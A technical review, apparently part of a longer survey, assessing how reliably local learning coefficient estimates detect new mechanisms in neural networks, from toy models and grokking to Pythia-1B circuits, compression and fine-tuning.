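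The conditions were favourable, though. Chen and colleagues started these runs near an arrangement of four arrows because that made transitions easier to see. The network was also small enough to use all 1,000 training examples at each of the 500 sampling steps. Even so, the estimates were negative at the most degenerate arrangements, although still in the correct order. The loss showed the same jumps, so the LLC detected nothing that wasn't already visible in the loss.

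The exact values for this network also imply that the estimate would miss a change in mechanism. An intermediate solution lies between the pentagon and the hexagon. In this solution, the network still ignores the sixth input but always outputs that input's average value.

| Solution | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, outputs zero for the sixth input | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, outputs the average for the sixth input | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
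| Hexagon, represents the sixth input | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Learning to guess a constant raises the LLC by 1.5 because it fixes three free parameters. Learning to represent the sixth input is surely a bigger change in mechanism, but it leaves the LLC at 8.5, so even a perfect estimator would not detect it. Gradient descent never made this second change in the published runs, so nobody has observed this predicted failure.

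In May 2026, a researcher posted a harsher test of the same kind of network on an online forum. The test was to detect a jump from about 1.81 to 2.00 in *effective rank*, which measures how fully the network uses its two dimensions. About a quarter of the 20 runs, which differed only in their seed, had a plateau followed by a clean jump. In those runs, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run, which agrees with Chen and colleagues.

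Two other results were less encouraging. When the researcher lowered the share of inputs that are zero from 0.7 to 0.3, the network kept only two of its inputs and no jump occurred, yet the LLC estimate drifted about three times as much. The network also began to represent individual inputs at around step 700, but the LLC responded to the jump in rank, which came late in training.

The post concludes that drift in the LLC is not a reliable sign of circuit formation, but the comparison doesn't quite establish that. A network that ends up with two inputs still has to learn to represent them, so some new mechanism formed even in the setting without a jump. Changing the share of zeros also changes the data and the size of typical errors, so the same amount of drift may not mean the same thing in both settings. This is one author's study of a toy model, reported without sampler settings, and it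 needs repeating before anyone treats the factor of three as a false-alarm rate.

The timing result is more worrying because it resembles the one from the small language model, where the induction circuit began to form well before the stage boundary. In both cases, the LLC marked a late part of the change.

Deciding when a transition happened can be difficult even in a toy model. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 60 networks of this kind to test whether the time a transition takes depends on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada identified transitions by looking for large drops in the smoothed loss. The fitted relationship changed sign under a cruder method that skipped the smoothing, and Lakkapragada called the experiment inconclusive. Whether a detector passes a test against such transitions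 could therefore depend on how the analyst identified them.

### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network soon gets its training examples right but fails on new ones for a long time, then abruptly improves on them as it moves from memorizing to generalizing. The usual task is addition on a clock face. A clock with 53 hours gives 2,809 possible sums, and the network typically trains on about 40% of them. Grokking is useful here because memorized answers and a general rule are different mechanisms, and the change can be dated from accuracy on the remaining sums, independently of the estimate.

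Cullen and colleagues made the most thorough measurements, averaging over 100 seeds of a network with 1,024 hidden units. They set nβ to 30 and γ to 5, and ran three chains of 600 draws after a burn-in of 100 steps. The average LLC estimate moved before, during and after the change in behaviour:

1. It rose to a peak while the network still answered only its training examples correctly.
2. It fell as accuracy on new examples rose sharply.
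3. It kept falling after accuracy had levelled off, and eventually reached a plateau.

The peak came first, but an analyst can't recognize it until the curve turns down. An average over 100 runs also doesn't show how much warning any single run would have given. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have so far matched changes in the LLC to known events only after training, and nobody has demonstrated a prediction.

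The continued fall in the third stage would be a false alarm for anyone looking for new behaviour. Cullen and colleagues think the network was simplifying its internal representation without changing its answers. This reading fits other measurements on modular arithmetic, which show the representation of the numbers still compressing at least 10,000 steps after the network generalizes.

Simpler measures marked the transition nearly as well as the LLC. In Cullen and colleagues' networks, the Hessian trace also peaked before generalization and then fell. It diverged from the LLC only afterwards, when it began to rise again. In another demonstration of grokking, the overall size of the weights followed almost the same curve as the LLC estimate.

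The reason the LLC falls is also less clear than it seems. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a solution with a higher LLC to one with a lower LLC. But for 53 hours and 1,024 hidden units, their formulas give at most 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing one, which is the opposite order. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first assumes that the input weights stay frozen. The second would also be lower if the trained network used fewer distinct units than it has. Still, the formulas as they stand don't explain the observed fall. The final estimate also grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width generalized, so its level alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

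In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) also found a gradual change in the LLC where a different measure changed suddenly. They trained a network on the same 53-hour task and estimated how many separate features it represented, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the first one's internal activity into simpler parts. The feature count dropped sharply at epoch 60, just as the network generalized. The LLC estimate rose early and then declined smoothly for the rest of training, with no distinct change at epoch 60. The two measures had a correlation of 0.908, but this is weak evidence that they changed at the same time, because any two curves that mostly decline will correlate strongly even if only one drops suddenly.

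The LLC curve can also show two changes as one. A student project, *developmental stages in multi problem grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on both addition and multiplication modulo 113. When the mix of problems was uneven, the model generalized on the more common operation much earlier. The student expected two stages in the LLC curve but found a single decline, which began earlier when the mix was more uneven. Spikes in the loss made the estimates noisy, and the noise might have hidden a second decline.

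Extra copies of a mechanism may not noticeably change the LLC. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a 2023 hackathon project, counted the separate circuits that trained networks used for addition. At the largest modulus tested, the count varied from four to seven, yet the LLC estimates were all within about 10% of each other. The team had expected this from the theory, at least for some training settings. The result suggests that a network could gain a circuit during training without a visible change in its LLC.

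None of these studies measured how often the LLC gives a false positive in runs that never grok. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on clock addition, of which 168 grokked, and estimated the LLC before and after the transition in those 168. The change in free energy was only weakly related to how long grokking took. The other 332 networks would have been a natural comparison group, but Lakkapragada did not estimate their LLCs.

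*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) shows how to score a detector properly, using one unrelated to the LLC. It tests the detector on new seeds, with five runs that grokked and twelve that didn't, and defines the start of grokking as the first step with over 99% accuracy on test examples. It reports the false-alarm rate and the amount of warning together. Either figure alone could mislead, because a detector can warn earlier just by raising the alarm more readily. Seventeen runs are too few for precise rates, but the same design would work for the LLC.

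Grokking may not create a new mechanism either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined ReLU networks trained on modular addition. Their weights were periodic, with phases related in the way the task requires. Much of this pattern remained even when so many training labels were wrong that the network never generalized. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. If that holds more widely, the jump in accuracy is closer to reweighting than to reorganization, and a detector of new mechanisms should flag an earlier event.

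### Choosing between two bracket rules

All of this evidence is of things happening at about the same time, so it can't show that one causes the other. *Patterning* instead reports an intervention in which researchers changed the training data to alter the LLCs of two competing algorithms, then checked which algorithm new models learned.

The task was to decide whether a string of brackets is properly nested, as "(())" is and "(()(" isn't. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets of each kind. The omitted strings show which rule a model has learned, because a nesting model rejects them and a counting model accepts them.

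By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner with two equally accurate solutions should prefer the one with the lower LLC. The researchers used susceptibilities to find training strings that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. They then generated more strings of two kinds:

- *Almost nested* strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". They were meant to raise the LLC of the nesting rule.
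- *Almost equal* strings also have two brackets too many of one kind, but closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones, as in "))(())". They were meant to raise the LLC of the counting rule.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them doesn't make either rule wrong. The researchers first measured the LLCs of 15 finished models on each dataset, then trained 100 new models on each.

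| Dataset | LLC of finished nesting models | LLC of finished counting models | Average accuracy of new models on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | rose substantially | hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | fell the most | fell less | 0.497 |

The first change worked as designed, and all 100 new models learned to count. The second was meant to shift new models towards nesting by making counting more complex. It did shift them towards nesting, but it lowered the LLC of both rules, and nesting's fell more. The researchers suggest that susceptibilities, which describe the effect of tiny changes in the data, may not predict the effect of larger ones.

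This is better evidence for a causal role than a match between two curves. The LLC gap between the rules moved in a known direction, and the new models changed accordingly both times. But the researchers changed the LLC only indirectly, by changing the data. The added strings also alter the gradients at every training step, so they could make one rule easier to learn for reasons unrelated to its LLC. Two datasets are too few to separate these explanations. A stronger test would use many datasets, including some that give one kind of string more weight without changing the LLC gap.

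A detector also relies on a new mechanism changing the LLC, but the experiment tested the reverse, whether the LLC influences which mechanism a model learns. It compared finished models, so the results don't show whether the estimate would change if a single model switched from counting to nesting during training.

### Sorting the false alarms and misses

Several things can move the estimate without a new mechanism:

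- A change of dataset. The 15 finished bracket models had different LLCs on different data, although none of their weights had changed.
- A slope at a checkpoint that isn't at a minimum.
- A change in curvature. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials to inputs between −1 and 1 and then to narrower ranges, which gave lower estimates. Lakkapragada's explanation is that different polynomials can agree on a narrow range, but two polynomials that agree on any interval are identical. More probably, high powers of small numbers are so tiny that the sampler can't tell many of the coefficients from irrelevant ones. For a related reason, Ji and colleagues use Fisher information as their main control in Pythia-1B.
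- Weights that stop mattering. Collapsing normalization weights may explain much of the fall that Hoogland and colleagues saw in their regression transformer.
- Simplification after learning, as in the networks that had already grokked.

New mechanisms can also leave little or no trace in the estimate:

- The old and new solutions can have the same LLC, like the second pentagon and the hexagon.
- The new mechanism can duplicate one that the network already has, like the extra circuits for clock addition.
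- Two changes can overlap. They may look like one, as addition and multiplication did, or partly cancel out, as probably happened when the receipts models began to memorize prices.
- The mechanism can start too small to register, like the first represented inputs in the forum test.

Keeping the dataset fixed removes the first kind of false alarm, and repeating the estimate with different sampler settings can expose false alarms caused by slope or curvature. Better sampling would not distinguish the pentagon from the hexagon, because their exact LLCs are equal. Detecting a change from one to the other requires a second measurement, such as the loss, a refined LLC or an ablation.

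## How reliable are the estimates in large language models?

Nobody can calculate the exact LLC of a large language model, so researchers can't check an estimate against the true value. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) found that estimates matched theory in networks of up to 100 million parameters, but those were deep linear networks rather than language models. For language models with a billion parameters or more, researchers have instead compared the estimates with the effect of ablating components of a known circuit and with the amount of compression a model can withstand.

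### A known circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues made the comparison with ablation. They chose bracket matching because a known algorithm gives an exact answer at every step. After "( [ ]", for example, the only correct closing bracket is ")". Their strings used four kinds of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. Pythia-1B is mediocre at this task. When the next token is a closing bracket, its top prediction is right 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also legal there. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

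The model has 144 components, made up of 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (the layers that process each token separately). Ji and colleagues found the bracket circuit through interventions, without using the loss landscape. They ablated each component in turn, then restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its preference for the correct bracket. After further tests, they settled on 26 components. These encode the current bracket, keep track of the open ones, look up the most recent open one, find its matching bracket and shape the final prediction.

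They confirmed the circuit on new strings. When they removed the directions in which it stores the open brackets, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The circuit therefore provides an independent record against which a detector can be tested.

They then measured the ablation effect of every component, and the landscape around its weights, at all 154 pretraining checkpoints. Most of these checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers can't date a change between them more precisely than that.

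### How far the sampler moves the weights

SGLD should explore parameters close to the checkpoint. To test this, Ji and colleagues ran it on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints each. They compared how far each chain moved the weights with the weights' typical size, and checked whether the model's predictions were still nearly the same at the end.

| Localization strength γ | Step size | Movement relative to typical weight size | Chains that preserved the predictions | Average loss when sampling the full model |
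|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 to 0.1 | 0.000005 to 0.000025 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The last column is the loss on closing brackets at the final checkpoint, which was 1.38 before sampling.

The first row shows the settings that Ji and colleagues used for a sweep of every component. A model that guessed uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would have a loss of 10.83, so the sampled models have lost nearly everything the original model learned. The noise in each update was about 100,000 times as large as the loss gradient term, so the chain was essentially a random walk.

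The second and third rows use the standard settings of a widely used library, with nβ at 636. At the smaller step size, the loss fell below its starting value because the chain in effect fine-tuned the model on the test strings, and the median estimate was −172. At the larger step size, the chain diverged for the full model and the MLPs.

More tuning doesn't solve the problem. After 160 steps of size 0.00001, the noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, regardless of the loss landscape. A typical weight in this model is about half that size. Ji and colleagues calculate that holding the movement to 5% of a typical weight requires a γ of about 700,000. At that strength the tether overwhelms the loss gradient, and the samples are just random noise around the checkpoint, which in Bayesian terms means they reflect only the prior. Their average rise in loss still measures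 the total curvature, but that can be measured without a sampler.

Samples that land too far from the checkpoint can also produce a curve that looks like growing complexity. If the sampled models always perform badly, their loss barely changes from one checkpoint to the next, so the estimate rises whenever the checkpoint's own loss falls. In the sweep, the full-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negated loss. Most of that match comes from the first 2,000 steps, when the loss falls fastest. Early in training, such a curve adds almost no information about when changes happen beyond what the loss already gives.

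These tests used plain SGLD. The preconditioned variant that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend would need a separate measurement.

### Separating curvature from the rest

For their main measurements, Ji and colleagues defined a region in which the predictions survive and kept their samples inside it. They varied one component at a time. A changed setting counts as inside the region if it meets these conditions at the full displacement and also at a half and a quarter of it:

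- The predictions differ from the checkpoint's by at most 0.02 in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities.
- The loss changes by at most 0.1, and accuracy by at most two percentage points.
- No weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size.

They also replaced the usual loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and can't be lower anywhere else, so every checkpoint is a minimum and the bias from a slope disappears. However, the result then describes how sensitive the current predictions are to changes in the weights, whether or not those predictions are right.

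Near a minimum, the average rise in loss for random displacements of size r is approximately

A · r² + B · r⁴

A is the *Fisher trace*, half the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and B is the *quartic coefficient*, which measures the first departure from a parabola. In the third layer's MLP at the final checkpoint, A is 0.506 and B is 1.215. If r is a tenth of the typical weight size, curvature adds 0.00506 to the loss and the quartic term adds only 0.00012.

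The two parts separate in three steps:

1. Pick a random direction, move the weights by r in both senses and average the two losses. This cancels the odd powers of r.
2. Do the same at r/2. The curvature part is now a quarter as large and the quartic part a sixteenth.
3. Subtract four times the second result from the first. The curvature cancels, which leaves ¾ · B · r⁴.

Inside the region, the loss was almost entirely quadratic. At a displacement of 2.5% of the typical weight size, it differed from a quadratic by a median of 0.04%. When Ji and colleagues increased the inverse temperature enough to measure well beyond the steepest directions, the quartic part was still only 0.03% of the LLC estimate. It became large (30% to 60% for MLPs) only at displacements that took the samples outside the region.

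So at the distances where the model still works, the LLC estimate added nothing measurable to the Fisher information. The exact LLC may still differ from a count of curved directions, but no sampler gets close to the exact value in a model of this size. One practical argument for the LLC is that it distinguishes a direction where the loss grows as x⁴ from a flat one. This result removes that argument, because the estimates can't reflect the difference if terms like x⁴ are too small to register.

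Curvature also doesn't give a single number of constrained directions for Pythia-1B, because the count depends on where the analyst puts the cutoff. The estimate counts directions whose curvature is above a cutoff, and raising the inverse temperature lowers that cutoff. The count kept growing about fourfold for each tenfold increase in inverse temperature, and faster still at the highest settings. If the model had a clear gap between directions that matter and directions that don't, the count would have leveled off at some point.

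### Do the estimates change when the circuit changes?

The most direct test of timing compares changes between neighbouring checkpoints. For each component, Ji and colleagues calculated the changes in a landscape measure and in the component's ablation effect over each interval. They then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of changes, controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The correlation would be 1 if both sets ranked the intervals in the same order, and about 0 if they were unrelated.

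The table gives medians over components for three measures. The *gain Fisher* is the curvature with respect to scaling a component's whole output up or down. The count uses a cutoff so low that it includes many nearly flat directions.

| Measure | All 144 components | 26 circuit components | 118 others | Against the typical component's ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
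| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The correlation of 0.51 for the Fisher trace is encouraging but leaves most of the variation unexplained, so many intervals contain a large change in one quantity without a large change in the other. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components, and it was 0.55 on a second set of strings for the 33 components measured there.

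The last column compares each component's landscape curve with the median ablation effect of all components, and the Fisher trace matches this median almost as well as it matches the component's own effect. This is a more serious problem, because it means a jump in one head's trace is mostly evidence that the whole model changed in that interval. The jump could help date a widespread change, but it wouldn't show which head to examine.

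A component's estimate can also change because of changes elsewhere in the model. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. A component's own weights accounted for only about a fifth of the change in its Fisher trace. The rest came from earlier layers, which supply its input, and from the parts of the model that use its output. Late in training the Fisher traces rose, even though the typical component's own weights would by themselves have lowered its trace. Anyone who treated each head's curve as a measure of that head alone would have attributed changes to it that happened elsewhere.

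The count of constrained directions has the opposite strength and weakness. It is much more specific to each component, since its match drops from 0.40 to 0.13 when the count is compared with the typical ablation effect. This is a reason to keep the counting idea behind the LLC, even though the count here comes entirely from curvature. But the match is close to zero for the circuit components, whose timing a researcher would most want to know. Ji and colleagues explain this as growth in strength along directions that were already constrained. A count can stay level during such growth, so it would not have shown when these components became more important.

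The gain Fisher matches ablation best, but this is nearly trivial because it measures the effect of scaling a component's output slightly, while ablation scales that output to zero. It is a useful substitute for ablation that takes little compute, but it is not independent evidence about the landscape. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining link with the ablation effect (0.07).

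The quartic coefficient, the part beyond curvature, had a correlation of −0.07 with changes in the ablation effect. It did track the estimates from the sampler that moved the weights too far, which suggests that those estimates mainly add a trend shared by the whole model to what curvature already measures. Higher-order terms did slightly better for pairs of components. A measure of how one component alters the model's response to another had correlations of 0.14 to 0.16 with the non-additive part of joint ablations in the circuit, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. This is the study's best evidence, though weak, that the landscape contains information about mechanisms beyond what curvature provides.

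### Two changes that a detector should have dated

Ablations showed that Pythia-1B reorganized parts of its bracket circuit during pretraining, most clearly the group of eight heads in the first layer. The score is the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one.

| | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the intact model | 3.55 | 3.54 |
| Drop when all eight heads are ablated together | 2.80 | 1.56 |
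| Sum of the drops when each is ablated alone | 0.08 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, removing any one head barely affected the model's performance, because the other heads compensated. By the final checkpoint, the heads made largely separate contributions. The intact model's score was the same at both checkpoints, so the change could not be detected from that score.

For this group, the sum of the eight Fisher traces followed changes in the heads' separate ablation effects, with a correlation of 0.71, but not changes in their joint effect, where the correlation was 0.03. Ji and colleagues also estimated an LLC for all eight heads together at three checkpoints. This joint estimate was 2% below the sum of the separate ones at step 32,000 and 6% below it at the end. The ablations showed that the heads became less redundant, even though the growing shortfall means that they shared more of their constrained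 directions. These two kinds of sharing are different, and because the shortfall could easily be read as growing redundancy, it would have been a poor guide to the reorganization.

Oddly, the estimates from the sampler that overshoots reached a low for the first-layer heads around the time when ablating single heads had the least effect, and rose as the heads began to matter separately. This deserves a follow-up, but the change took tens of thousands of steps, and the ablation effects in that comparison come from six checkpoints.

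The second case concerns three heads in the eighth layer, tested on strings with two kinds of bracket. One head contributed most at step 1,000, another at step 3,000, and the third at the end of training. At step 32,000, ablating either of the first two improved the score. The Fisher traces, measured on strings with four kinds of bracket, don't show these differences in role. Between step 32,000 and the end, all three traces rose by about 0.02, similar to the rise in the rest of the model.

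### From synthetic brackets to natural text

Ji and colleagues also ranked components at the final checkpoint by LLC estimate and by ablation effect. For the LLC estimates, they used a slower sampler that rejects bad steps, and all of the estimates passed their convergence checks. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 on the synthetic strings and 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Among attention heads alone, it was 0.51 on the synthetic strings and −0.18 on brackets in natural text.

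The circuit still matters in natural text, where removing the directions that store the open brackets lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%. But the natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one, and Ji and colleagues had identified the circuit on synthetic strings only. The correlations also depend on the units of the perturbation, and were 0.86 and 0.56 when they perturbed every weight by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix.

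These figures describe one checkpoint, so they don't measure timing, but they matter for deciding which heads to ablate after finding a turning point. If the heads' estimates are almost unrelated to their importance on the text of interest, a bend in one head's curve is a weak reason to ablate that head rather than another. Estimates that closely match importance on a tidy synthetic task may not do so on ordinary text.

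Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model on one synthetic task, with one main batch of inputs and one fixed choice of units. Other models might show a closer match between loss landscape and mechanism, or no match at all.

### Compression as a second check

A model whose parameters need little precision should be easy to compress. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used this idea to check LLC estimates in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main method of compression was *quantization*, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values:

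1. Choose a number of intervals for the grid, and choose its range to keep the loss as low as possible.
2. Round every weight to the nearest value on the grid and measure the rise in loss.
3. Find the coarsest grid that raises the loss by no more than 0.5. The finer this grid has to be, the less compressible the model is.

The volume law suggests why this should relate to the LLC. With d parameters and a grid spacing of h, each cell of the grid has a volume of h^d. The parameters with a loss within ε of the minimum fill a volume of about ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. If a cell has to fit into that volume, h can be at most about ε^(λ/d), and each weight needs about

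(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits. A higher LLC therefore calls for a finer grid. Urdshals and colleagues present this as an informal argument, since a cell can have a small enough volume and still have the wrong shape to fit.

The measurements agreed with the prediction over much of training. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed finer grids, and linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, the fits leave out some checkpoints in each model, and the study covers only steps 2,000 to 90,000 because later checkpoints showed signs of unstable training. Cruder rounding gave worse fits. When Urdshals and colleagues instead compressed the weight matrices by splitting them into smaller ones, compressibility mostly followed the estimate, but in the largest model it levelled off late in training while the estimate kept rising.

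This is good evidence that the estimates reflect some real property of large models, but much weaker evidence that they are close to the exact LLC. Urdshals and colleagues point out that their estimates are only in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters, and they call such values unrealistic. They set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the samples had an average loss about 3.3 higher than the checkpoint's, which corresponds to dividing the probability of the correct token by about 28. Samples like these are far outside any region where the model's predictions stay intact. Rounding the weights until the loss rises by 0.5 is also a substantial disturbance. Both measurements may therefore reflect how well a model tolerates large changes to its weights, and they could agree for that reason even if neither captures the loss landscape close to the checkpoint.

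The agreement doesn't establish anything about timing either. In most of the models, the LLC estimate and the fineness of the grid both rose smoothly with training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the grid against the training step gives much the same curve as plotting it against the LLC. Two quantities that both rise steadily will fit a straight line well even if they respond to different events. A new circuit could form at step 20,000 without changing either curve enough to worsen the fit much.

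Removing the shared trend can greatly weaken a correlation. In Pythia-1B, the raw correlation over training between a component's Fisher trace and its ablation effect was 0.59, but it fell to 0.15 once Ji and colleagues accounted for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The compression study would need a similar comparison, preferably of changes between neighbouring checkpoints, before it could support using the LLC to date a reorganization. The method of reading stages from plateaus also looks less promising, because the smooth curves have few plateaus.

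### Is the right order enough?

The usual defence of the estimates is that their order can be right even when their values are wrong. Urdshals and colleagues rely on a version of this defence. The inverse temperature affects their estimates in ways nobody fully understands, so they compare only checkpoints of the same model, with the same sampler settings, and hypothesize that its effect doesn't distort the comparison.

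This defence is well supported for comparisons between components. When Ji and colleagues changed the settings of their slower sampler for 18 components on the synthetic strings, the values changed up to fourfold, but the order of the components stayed nearly the same.

| Change | Median ratio of new estimate to old | Rank correlation of components |
|---|---|---|
| Half the displacement | 0.25 | 0.99 |
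| Twice the displacement | 3.86 | 0.98 |
| Half the inverse temperature | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Twice the inverse temperature | 1.95 | 0.99 |

Even the overshooting sampler passed this kind of test. Averaging only its last 60 steps instead of all of them nearly doubled the typical estimate but left the order of the components almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.994. Its losses were still climbing in 90% of cases, so the chains had not settled. A stable order therefore doesn't prove that a sampler works, because a faulty sampler can make the same errors each time.

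Finding when a change happened requires the order of checkpoints rather than of components, and the choice of units can greatly affect that order. Ji and colleagues measured some Fisher traces in both fixed and relative units. In fixed units, a displacement means the same change to the weights at every checkpoint. In relative units, it is proportional to the size of the weights at that checkpoint. The table shows the traces for the third layer's MLP.

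| Step | Fisher trace, fixed units | Fisher trace, relative units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.801 | 0.125 |
| 512 | 1.395 | 0.080 |
| 2,000 | 0.344 | 0.053 |
| 8,000 | 0.204 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.243 | 0.345 |
| 143,000 | 0.506 | 0.506 |

Over training, the trace falls to less than a fifth of its starting value in fixed units but quadruples in relative units. It is lowest at step 8,000 in the first column and at step 2,000 in the second. Both columns describe the same weights and predictions, and they differ because the weights grew during training. The exact LLC would be the same in either set of units. Across the seven components that Ji and colleagues measured both ways, the two curves had a median rank correlation of only 0.60.

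Keeping the sampler's settings constant doesn't remove this ambiguity, because a constant γ in ordinary weight units is itself a choice of fixed units, and the theory gives no reason to prefer that choice for dating a reorganization. A turning point that appears in only one set of units needs other evidence before anyone treats it as an event in the model.

### The cost of a curve

One LLC estimate for Pythia-6.9B took Urdshals and colleagues about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end GPU. At that rate, 200 checkpoints would take 700 hours, or about a month on one GPU. Their chains ran for only 100 steps each. Checking whether longer chains give the same estimate would take more GPU time, as would repeating the 200 estimates with other settings. Estimating the LLC separately for individual attention heads would multiply the number of runs again.

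Working directly with curvature avoids long chains but still takes a lot of compute. For each checkpoint of Pythia-1B, the main sweep by Ji and colleagues used just 128 short strings, yet required about 55,000 loss evaluations and 28,000 curvature calculations, which are more computationally intensive. A researcher with limited compute could start with widely spaced checkpoints and add more where the curve bends. This would avoid most of the computation when the change is slow, but it could miss a brief spike between two checkpoints, like the ones Carroll and colleagues saw in some of their small models.

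## What changes when the tool is applied to fine-tuning?

Almost all the LLC curves described so far come from models trained from random initialization on one kind of data. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, switches the data, runs for far fewer steps and often trains a different set of parameters. Each difference affects what a rise or fall in the curve can mean.

### Choosing the loss

The LLC depends on the data, so a fine-tuned model has one LLC on its pretraining data and another on its fine-tuning data. *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (Munn and Wei, 2025) defines a separate loss and LLC for each dataset.

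The LLC can differ between the pretraining and fine-tuning losses even in a model with only two weights, u and v. Suppose the model outputs both weights directly and the loss is the squared error. The pretraining data contain a target only for u, which is 0, so the pretraining loss is u². The fine-tuning data add a target of 1 for v, so the fine-tuning loss is u² + (v − 1)². After fine-tuning, u is 0 and v is 1, which minimizes both losses. The LLC there is 1/2 under the pretraining loss and 1 under the fine-tuning loss. This violates an assumption of Munn and Wei's main result, that the LLC is no higher on the fine-tuning data than on the pretraining data.

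If fine-tuning moves v gradually from 0 to 1, an ideal sampler with nβ at 100 and γ at 1 would return the values in the table. The last column uses the squared distance from the checkpoint's own outputs on the fine-tuning inputs instead of the loss, much as Ji and colleagues did for Pythia-1B.

| v | Pretraining loss | Fine-tuning loss | Distance from own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −99.0 | 1.0 |
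| 0.5 | 0.5 | −24.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Nothing reorganizes here, because only the value of v changes. The pretraining loss doesn't depend on v, so its column is constant. The fine-tuning column rises by 100 because the checkpoint's loss falls. The sampler finds the new minimum from every checkpoint, so the entries differ only in the reference loss, which is the checkpoint's own loss. Each entry is 1 minus 100 times that loss.

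The last column stays at 1 because v affects the outputs throughout. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had earlier proposed a similar *behavioral loss*, because standard singular learning theory isn't fully suited to finding degeneracy inside a model. The drawback is that a house-sales model that reliably copies the wrong name may be as tightly constrained as one that copies the right name.

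A researcher could also use a fixed third dataset, such as held-out sales notes with the names in both orders. Any change in the curve would then come from the weights rather than the data. But the estimate approximates the LLC only if the checkpoints are close to minima of the loss on that dataset. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* describes a case that meets this condition, in which networks steer a mouse to cheese on a grid. In some training levels the cheese can be anywhere, and in the rest it is always in the top-left corner. Changing the mix changes the loss but not which strategies are optimal (as long as both kinds of level occur), so one fixed loss can be used to estimate the LLC for models trained on different mixes. Fine-tuning usually fails to meet this condition, because the pretrained model is not yet optimal on the new task.

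### Starting away from a minimum

In the two-weight model, the pretraining loss stays at its minimum because the two tasks don't conflict. Real fine-tuning often makes a model somewhat worse on its pretraining data. When this happens, the model starts near a minimum of the pretraining loss and moves away from it toward a minimum of the fine-tuning loss, so neither loss is safe to use for estimating the local learning coefficient throughout the run.

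*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a negative estimate is a warning that a checkpoint is not a minimum. A positive estimate doesn't prove that the checkpoint is one. For example, if a slope in the loss takes 20 off an estimate of 100, the result is 80, which is still plausible. As the slope fades, the estimate rises early in the run. Real changes may come just as early, since about 200 examples were enough to make a Llama model give in to hints.

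Researchers often get usable estimates from checkpoints that are not exact minima. Chen and Murfet (2025) offer an explanation in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They break the data into patterns of different strengths and prove, under certain assumptions, that LLC estimates are insensitive to patterns weaker than a threshold. In effect, the estimate describes the loss landscape for a simplified version of the data. A checkpoint that has learned the strong patterns can be close to a minimum for the simplified data even if it isn't at one for the full data. The inverse temperature controls how much detail the estimate includes.

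This is reassuring when the fine-tuning data differ from the pretraining data only in faint details, but much less so when the model gets the main pattern of the new task wrong, as the house-sales model does at first. The same result also suggests that the estimate could miss a change altogether. The difference between buyers and sellers may be too faint in general text to affect the estimate, and the curve would then stay flat while the model learns to use roles.

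### Short runs and sparse checkpoints

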